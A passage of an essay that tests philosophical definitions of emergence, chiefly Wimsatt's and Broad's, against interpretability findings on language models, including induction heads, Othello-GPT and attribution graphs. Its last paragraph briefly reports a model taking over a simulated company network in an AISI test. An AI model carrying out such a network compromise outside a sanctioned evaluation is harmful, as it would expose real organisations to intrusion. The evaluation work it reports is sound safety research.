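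If the parts are instead the five frequencies, the scores are close to aggregative. The frequencies' contributions to an answer's score add up, so their order and grouping don't matter. With equal weights, the right answer beats the answer that is 8 too high by 3.6 points. Removing frequency 35 reduces this lead to 1.6 points, and then removing frequency 52 reduces it to 0.2. Each removal takes away a fixed amount, whichever other frequencies have been removed. The mechanism that produces each contribution is still highly organized. Whether the network gives the right answer isn't aggregative, because it depends on which score is highest.

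The induction circuit fails the conditions more clearly:

- Rearrangement: if the two heads trade layers, the search takes place before the record it needs exists. Amplifiers in series can trade places because each does the same thing to any signal, but these heads do different jobs.
- Size: taking away one head can remove the ability altogether instead of slightly reducing it.
- Regrouping: if we put the heads in separate groups and measure what each group can do alone, neither continues the pattern, so adding the results does not give what the pair can do.
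- Interaction: the later head depends on what the earlier one has written.

Experiments that remove one component at a time can miss such a dependence. Suppose two induction heads do the same job, and either is enough. Removing one leaves the ability intact, so both look unimportant, but removing both destroys it. Olsson and colleagues warn that the importance of similar heads can be missed in this way. The losses from removing each head alone add up to less than the loss from removing both, whereas for the previous-token head and the induction head they add up to more. The interaction condition fails in both cases, because each head's contribution depends on whether the other is present.

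### Swapping and deleting whole layers

Large language models are more robust to changes in their layers than these circuits suggest. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark deleted single layers from trained models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. These experiments test Wimsatt's conditions directly, because the remaining parameters were not retrained.

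The design of transformers helps to explain the result. Each layer adds something to a running total and does not replace it. If the total is $x$ before two layers that compute $f$ and $g$, then after them it is

$$x + f(x) + g\big(x+f(x)\big)$$

If they trade places, it is

$$x + g(x) + f\big(x+g(x)\big)$$

When neither layer responds much to what the other has added, the output is close to $x+f(x)+g(x)$ whichever layer comes first. Middle layers seem to behave roughly this way on much ordinary text. But the order does matter, at least for repeated patterns, when one layer has a previous-token head and the other has an induction head.

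Average accuracy can hide such exceptions. If a circuit is essential for one token in fifty, destroying it reduces overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, even if the model loses a whole ability. In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Qi Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers of a Llama 2 model in different orders and found that performance declined gradually, but more steeply on mathematics and reasoning than on some other tests. So whether a large model passes the rearrangement test depends on the task and on how much error the tester accepts, as it does for Wimsatt's real amplifiers.

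### A board or a bag of rules

In some networks, researchers can find a useful internal structure and still disagree about what it is. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and turn over lines of the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The network was trained only on lists of moves, but its developers could read the state of the board from its internal activity.

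Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a possible case of emergence through compression, because a board is a compact summary of a long list of moves. But they cite a later analysis that describes the network as a large "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might be that if someone has just played on a certain square, and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied, those two discs probably changed colour. The network could use hundreds of such rules to track most positions without representing how capturing works in general.

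The evidence that the network uses its board to choose moves, which they also consider weak, is stronger than they suggest. In the original experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity to match a different board, and its predictions largely changed to moves that were legal on the new board. If the board were only a by-product of the computation, changing it would not have had that effect.

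Both descriptions may be partly right, since a collection of local rules could work out the state of the board, which later layers then use. Researchers can test how much the board explains by comparing games that reach the same position through different moves. If the same player moves next, the legal moves are the same, so a network that relied only on the board would make the same predictions in each game. Any differences in the predictions would come from the game's history.

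The dispute matters more for some definitions of emergence than for others. For Krakauer and colleagues, a huge collection of special rules would be a poor coarse-graining. In Wimsatt's terms, emergence depends on how the rules combine. The moves' scores may be nearly aggregative relative to the rules if each rule independently adds points to certain moves, but not if some rules work only on the results of others.

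### How large the explanations become

Modern commercial models are much harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of features, which are easier to interpret because each tends to respond to one recognizable thing. They then drew a graph for each prompt, showing which features affected other features and which affected the answer.

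When the model adds 36 and 59, for example, some features estimate the sum, while others determine that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Either result alone would leave several possible answers, but together they give 95. The ability therefore depends on how the model combines the two results, and it has at least a partial reductive explanation.

The explanation is incomplete. The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts. Each graph covers one prompt, not an ability in general, and the features leave part of the model's activity unexplained. The researchers also took as given which earlier tokens each attention head draws on, so the graphs can't explain an induction head's main step, which is choosing the earlier token to copy. Finally, they had to prune the graphs to make them readable. Krakauer and colleagues quote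 their remark that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

A huge graph is still an explanation in terms of parts and their interactions, so its size is not evidence against emergence in Wimsatt's sense or for irreducibility. It is evidence against the model having a compact higher-level description, which is what Krakauer and colleagues look for. But a graph may also be large because researchers have chosen the wrong parts. Before anyone found the five frequencies in the rotation network, the only description available was a list of every neuron, which takes far more space than the frequencies and a rule from trigonometry.

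Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks an example of "the pitfalls of reductionism", because researchers know every part exactly and still don't understand the whole. They think the field relies on an unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. The rotation network and the induction circuit support the conjecture for small networks, and they count against the claim in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that such explanations must fail in principle. If the conjecture is false for large models, people can't understand those models' abilities, but Broad's archangel could still follow the whole graph.

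## What follows from calling an ability of a language model emergent

People who agree about a language model's scores can still disagree about whether its abilities are emergent. Some also expect the answer to settle other questions, such as whether anyone can understand the model or whether it is dangerous. Researchers have recently argued that the abilities are not emergent, that they are, and that nobody has yet shown that they are. Each of these three conclusions depends on an assumption about what "emergent" means as well as on facts about models.

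### Explained, and therefore not emergent

When a prompt contains a few solved examples, a large model can often pick up the task from them, which researchers call in-context learning. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. In-context learning, memory and knowledge of language account for the abilities that people have called emergent.
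2. If these account for an ability, it is not truly emergent.
3. So the abilities are not truly emergent.

The evidence for the first premise comes from testing models without examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's group tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of how language works rather than reasoning.

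Chatbots do many tasks without examples in the prompt, but they have also had instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Lu and colleagues suspect that tuned models use in-context learning implicitly. Three of the five researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), followed this up in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with the base models they had started from. They gave the base models examples in the prompt and the tuned models only the question. The two kinds tended to do well on the same tasks. On six BIG-Bench tasks, three of which Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models couldn't solve with examples.

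Both kinds of model also did worse when the researchers replaced informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2", and both did poorly when the prompt was in Scottish Gaelic. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuned models, like base models, extrapolate from patterns in the text they were first trained on. They also cite earlier findings that tuned models struggle with addition in base 9, where 7 plus 5 is written 13, though people who have only used base 10 struggle with that too.

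The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a base model scores 10%, 20% and 30% on three tasks and the tuned model scores 60%, 70% and 95%, the tasks rank in the same order for both, although tuning has greatly changed what the model can do. The result on the BIG-Bench tasks is more relevant, but it covers only six tasks and models of at most 13 billion parameters.

GPT-3's ability to add doesn't fit the first premise well. The largest model got 34% of three-digit sums right without any examples in the prompt, while a blind guess would almost never be right. OpenAI found very few of the problems in the model's training data. The premise holds only if this much arithmetic counts as knowledge of language.

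Berti and colleagues object that the findings may be out of date, because later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 did far better on mathematics and science questions. But higher scores alone don't refute the explanation, because if tuned models use in-context learning implicitly, better models may simply be better at it.

Even if the first premise is true, whether the conclusion follows depends on what "truly emergent" means. It does not follow under Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires only that larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack. All eight GPT-3 models saw solved examples of three-digit addition, but only the largest could make much use of them. In-context learning may explain how that model succeeded, but the smaller ones still got most of the sums wrong. The conclusion also does not follow under Wimsatt's definition, because an ability from in-context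 learning can depend on how the model's parts are organized.

The second premise needs a definition of emergence that excludes explanation, and some philosophers have proposed such definitions. Landsman (2013), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, recalls Samuel Alexander's view that emergent qualities "admit no explanation". He adds that emergence seems to appeal to many writers mainly because it opposes reduction. By contrast, *Open Problems in Mathematical Biology* (2022) says that anyone who claims a phenomenon is emergent must explain it rigorously, with a detailed mechanism. By that standard, explaining an ability is part of showing that it is emergent.

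Even Broad's definition doesn't quite support Lu and colleagues' conclusion. Broad excluded properties that someone could deduce from the parts, but in-context learning is another ability of the whole model, not one of its parts. Similarly, if we hear that a man can assemble any wardrobe he buys because he is good at following diagrams, we learn something about his abilities but nothing about his nerve cells. A follower of Broad could accept all the experiments and still maintain that in-context learning is irreducible. The circuit of induction heads is evidence against that view, but the experiments with prompts are not.

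Lu and colleagues' results instead support the conclusion that many apparently separate abilities may be one ability applied to different tasks. If twenty test scores rise because models have become better at using examples, developers who want to predict what the next model will do should study how it uses examples rather than treat the scores as unrelated.

A sceptic could also argue that in-context learning improves predictably with scale, so abilities that depend on it are predictable and therefore not emergent. Krakauer and colleagues describe the proposal in roughly this way. This argument uses a definition of emergence closer to the one in machine learning, but it needs more evidence, because removing examples doesn't show how large a model must be to use them for a particular task, only that the model needs them.

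### Cooperation among neurons

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík reaches the opposite conclusion in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He finds it unclear what Lu's group would count as "truly" emergent, and suggests they want an improvement that comes from the model's internal states alone. He replies that inputs are integral to how a network operates, and that nothing at the level of neurons marks some inputs as examples and others as the question.

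This reply goes too far, because researchers can leave the examples out and see what changes. But Havlík is right that the model matters too. Examples have no effect without a network that can use them, as the smaller GPT-3 models show.

He himself argues that a network's abilities are emergent because they come from the nonlinear cooperation of many simple neurons, none of which has those abilities. He also holds that there is no satisfactory way to deduce them from each neuron's activity, "in principle and even more so in practice". Wimsatt could accept the claim about cooperation but reject the claim about deduction, and a very small network shows why.

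Many staircases have a lamp with a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Two artificial neurons can then work out whether the lamp is on:

$$z=\max(0,\,x+y)-2\max(0,\,x+y-1)$$

With both switches down, $z$ is 0. With one up, it is 1, and with both up, it is $2-2=0$. Neither neuron can do this alone. The left neuron gives 0, 1 and 2 in the three cases, and the right neuron gives 0, 0 and 1 before the network doubles and subtracts its output. Swapping the neurons' outgoing connections changes the results to 0, −2 and −3, so the ability depends on organization and is emergent in Wimsatt's sense.

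Nonlinearity is essential in this example. Without the instruction to replace negative numbers by 0, the formula would simplify to $2-x-y$, and the lamp would seem brightest with both switches down. Havlík makes the general point that linear layers could be merged into one, so a network without nonlinear functions could not learn complicated patterns. But emergence in Wimsatt's sense doesn't require nonlinearity. His parallel amplifiers are linear, since doubling the signal doubles the output, and their total gain still depends on how they are connected.

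Anyone who knows the two neurons and their connections can deduce what the pair will do. The same is true of a large model, although the calculation is much longer. Running a trained network means computing its output from its input and parameters by a fixed procedure. For the largest GPT-3, this takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 350 billion operations. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 11,000 years to finish the calculation for one token, but Broad's archangel could do it easily.

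The archangel could deduce a whole ability in this way. To find out how well GPT-3 adds numbers below 1,000, it could work through all one million pairs and count the right answers. It could even work through every possible prompt. GPT-3 accepts at most 2,048 tokens at a time and has a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of prompts is finite, though it has more than 9,600 digits.

Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed parameters is, in theory, deterministic. He therefore needs to explain why computing the output doesn't count as deducing it, and he suggests several reasons.

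First, "from the activity of individual neurons" might exclude the connections between them. In that case the claim is true, but it is also true of the oscillator for an engineer who has a list of components and no wiring diagram. Broad, by contrast, allowed the archangel to know how the parts were arranged.

Another possible reason comes from Bedau, whose work Havlík cites. Bedau calls a system's behaviour weakly emergent if simulating the system is the only way to find out what it will do. But Bedau counts simulation as a way of deriving the behaviour, so weak emergence is incompatible with the claim that no derivation exists even in principle. It would also be hard to prove that a particular network has no short-cut that avoids simulation. The network that adds by rotation has one, because ordinary addition gives the same answers.

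Havlík also stresses how sensitive training is to small differences. He cites an experiment in which changing one initial parameter by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing all the initial parameters again at random. He compares this to the weather, which forecasters can't predict far ahead because they can't measure the air precisely enough. A computer, however, stores each parameter with a limited number of digits, so engineers can copy them exactly. Sensitivity makes it hard to guess what training will produce, but it doesn't stop anyone from calculating what a finished model will do.

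Havlík points out that philosophers still debate whether physicists can deduce the laws of thermodynamics from the motion of particles, since some quantities in the derivation have to come from experiments. A network has no such gap, because its engineers have every number that the calculation needs.

His claim would be better if it were about understanding. A person can't tell from a record of 350 billion multiplications and additions why the model failed to carry a 1, and for most abilities of large models, nobody can yet give a short and accurate explanation. But these are limits on what people can follow, so they don't support a claim about what is possible in principle.

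### New variables inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard than either side. In their view, calling an ability emergent requires at least finding coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict the behaviour without the details of individual parameters. They think the term typically applies when at least some of these five conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind leads to a new internal organization, which has a simpler description.
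2. Criticality: the system reorganizes rapidly as some control variable changes, as water does at its freezing point, and the new organization needs a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compact internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: it discovers a set of elements that serve as an internal "alphabet" for regularities in the data.
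5. Generalization: it can use what it has learned from one task to solve different tasks.

The network that adds by rotation seems to meet the conditions on compression and novel bases, since five frequencies replace the thousands of sums it had memorized. It does not meet the condition on generalization, because although it can complete sums it has never seen, it can add only on a clock with 113 hours.

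They find the evidence for emergence in language models incomplete. They consider three kinds of claim: that abilities improve sharply with scale, that models have abilities nobody specifically trained them for, and that models contain internal models of the world. The first two depend on assumptions that nobody has conclusively verified, including that the abilities are new and general, that simpler models lack them, and that the models have not relied on memorized text. On the third, they cite work showing how hard it is to recover an accurate world model from a system that predicts the next token.

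Krakauer and colleagues also argue that a jump in a graph of scores is a poor substitute for a phase transition, because temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" stands for a huge collection of text, billions of interacting parameters, or both. Du and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. In their experiments, models with the same pre-training loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so scores could largely be predicted from one number. But the loss only measures how well a model predicts text, and Krakauer and colleagues want variables that describe what happens inside the model.

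They conclude that emergence is unproven, which is a weaker claim than Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the abilities are not emergent. This is the most careful of the three arguments, but its premise about what "emergent" means is a choice. Someone who prefers Wimsatt's definition needs much less evidence, because swapping or removing some components and seeing whether the ability survives may be enough to show that it depends on organization.

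### Order from simple parts and order from training data

Krakauer and colleagues demand evidence from inside a language model because training adapts its components individually, as evolution and learning adapt those of brains and economies. Such systems take in a great deal of structure from their environment, which they call "knowledge-in" emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complicated behaviour arises from many simple, nearly identical components that follow simple rules, as when molecules form a fluid.

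Water molecules contain no instructions for making whirlpools, so when a whirlpool appears, we know that interactions among the molecules produced it. But a language model's training text contains sums, chess games and legal arguments. When the model produces something similar, it may have learned a general method or stored many special cases.

Addition shows the difference. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries. The method children learn needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it also works for longer numbers. Both get every three-digit sum right, so testing only three-digit sums can't reveal which one a model uses. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit sums right but only about a quarter of four-digit ones, so it had evidently not fully learned the children's method. Its errors in carrying suggest, however, that it had learned part of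 something like it.

Language models can still count as emergent under this distinction. The researchers' examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocks of birds and networks of neurons that can recover a whole memory from a fragment. In each case, scientists can describe both the local mechanism and the large-scale property. The researchers rule out claiming emergence from the large-scale property alone. Requiring both descriptions is sensible given their definition, and the example of addition suggests that it is good advice for anyone who wants to know what a model has learned.

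They add that engineered systems have variables that make the small details irrelevant, since otherwise nobody could build or use them. But people rarely call such systems emergent, because a designer aimed at the result. They write that we would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training "programs" it into a model.

Under Wimsatt's definition, whether a property is emergent doesn't depend on whether someone designed the system to have it. When an engineer connects a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to make a circuit that oscillates, its frequency still depends on how the components are organized. The frequency would be the same if a child happened to connect the same components in the same way.

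The difficulty is clearer with quartz, which Krakauer and colleagues contrast with engineered systems. Manufacturers grow quartz crystals and cut them to vibrate 32,768 times a second in watches, which works because pressure and voltage affect each other in quartz. This property comes from the same arrangement of silicon and oxygen atoms in natural and manufactured crystals. If design ruled out emergence, the property would be emergent in natural crystals but not in manufactured ones.

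Design still matters to whether anyone should be surprised by an ability. A watchmaker isn't surprised when a quartz watch keeps time, because it was designed to. Developers of language models have less reason to expect addition, since they train a model to predict the next token, not to add. They still have some reason to expect it, because some of the tokens in the training data are the answers to sums. A model that learns to add will predict those tokens better, so training favours addition.

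*Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences* (2019) treats aggregativity as a property of things, not of theories, so a failure of aggregativity depends on what the system is like and not on what anyone knows or intends. The paper also notes that Wimsatt's criterion doesn't seem to apply to a comparison between two systems when neither is part of the other. Neither of two separately trained models is part of the other, so Wimsatt's definition can be applied to addition inside GPT-3, but not to the difference between GPT-3 and a smaller model.

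### An argument that changes its meaning

With so many definitions in use, it is easy to start an argument with one and finish it with another. Consider this one:

1. Three-digit addition is an emergent ability of GPT-3.
2. Nobody could explain an emergent property of a system from the system's parts.
3. So nobody could explain from GPT-3's parts how it adds.

Both premises sound respectable. Machine-learning researchers have published the first, and philosophers since Broad have accepted something like the second. The argument would be valid if "emergent" meant the same in both, so we can test it by fixing one meaning throughout:

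| Meaning of "emergent" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models and present in larger ones | true for the GPT-3 family | false |
| Irreducible to the parts | false, if running the network counts as deduction | true by definition |
| Dependent on organization | very plausible | false |

Induction heads are a counterexample to the second premise in the first row. The improvement they bring appeared only in models with more than one layer, yet researchers have explained how two cooperating heads produce it. The oscillator is a counterexample in the last row, because its frequency depends on organization and an engineer can calculate it.

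In the middle row, the second premise is safe, but the first now means that addition is irreducible. OpenAI's scores don't establish this, and the archangel's calculation shows the opposite. Someone who thinks an explanation must be something people can understand may reject the word "false" in that row. They would then have to show that nobody could ever find such an explanation, and a table of scores can't establish that either.

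No single meaning of "emergent" makes both premises true. The argument seems to work only because a reader accepts the first premise in the machine-learning sense and the second in the philosophical sense.

A reader can make a similar mistake in the other direction with Lu and colleagues' argument. If the reader first takes "not truly emergent" to mean that in-context learning accounts for an ability, and later that larger models gained nothing, they will conclude that the jump from 8% to 80% on addition problems never happened, which the experiments don't support.

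### Which conclusions each sense allows

People who call an ability emergent often suggest that it appeared suddenly, that nobody could have foreseen it, that nobody can explain it, that it is general, or that it is dangerous. The table shows which of these conclusions follow from the word alone. "No" means the conclusion needs separate evidence, not that it is false.

| Sense of "emergent" | Sudden? | Unforeseeable? | Inexplicable? | General? | Dangerous? |
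|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | no | no | no | no | no |
| Appears sharply at a size nobody foresaw | yes, on the score used | no, only unforeseen | no | no | no |
| Not explicitly trained for | no | no | no | no | no |
| Irreducible to the parts | no | only from the parts alone | yes, from the parts | no | no |
| Dependent on organization | no | no | no | no | no |
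| Derivable only by simulation | no | only without simulation or experience | no | no | no |
| Novel and robust | no | no | no | no | no |
| New coarse-grained variables inside the network | no | no | no | no, but it may help | no |

Wei and colleagues infer from their definition that nobody can predict emergent abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models", which may make the first row look too strict. Even if the inference holds, it rules out only one method of forecasting. It also doesn't follow strictly from the definition, since an ability could be absent in small models and then appear exactly where we would have predicted by fitting a curve to those models' token probabilities.

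The row for novel and robust behaviour has a "no" under "inexplicable" because emergence in that sense is logically independent of reduction, according to *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014). Some emergent behaviour has a reduction and some may not, so calling an ability emergent doesn't settle whether it has one. Robust behaviour also need not be general. A model's skill at addition might survive many changes to its parameters and still be useless for multiplication.

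Coarse-grained variables come closest to supporting a claim that an ability is general. A model that has found a compact rule can often apply it to new cases, just as the children's method of addition works for numbers of any length. But the rule may cover only one kind of problem. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they define as using coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems. They point out that a pocket calculator contains many efficient methods but can't draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. In 2025 they considered emergent intelligence unproven in language models.

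Every entry in the danger column is "no". Adding three-digit numbers is emergent under several of these definitions and is harmless. A model that recited a memorized recipe for a poison would be dangerous, though it would need only recall. The harm an ability can do depends on what it lets people or the model do and on the safeguards in place.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their findings that concerns about models posing an existential threat are overstated. They write that people have based such concerns on the possibility of models solving tasks well beyond their training data. Evidence that models can't make truly novel inferences would count against any fear that depends on such inferences. But the experiments tested whether tuning gives models of up to 13 billion parameters abilities that their base models lack, not the limits of what any model could do.

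Many dangers don't depend on novelty. When Claude Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in AISI's tests, it may have only combined techniques that people had already described on the web. That would make the ability less mysterious, and perhaps not "truly emergent" for Lu and colleagues, but a real company with the same weaknesses would be just as exposed.
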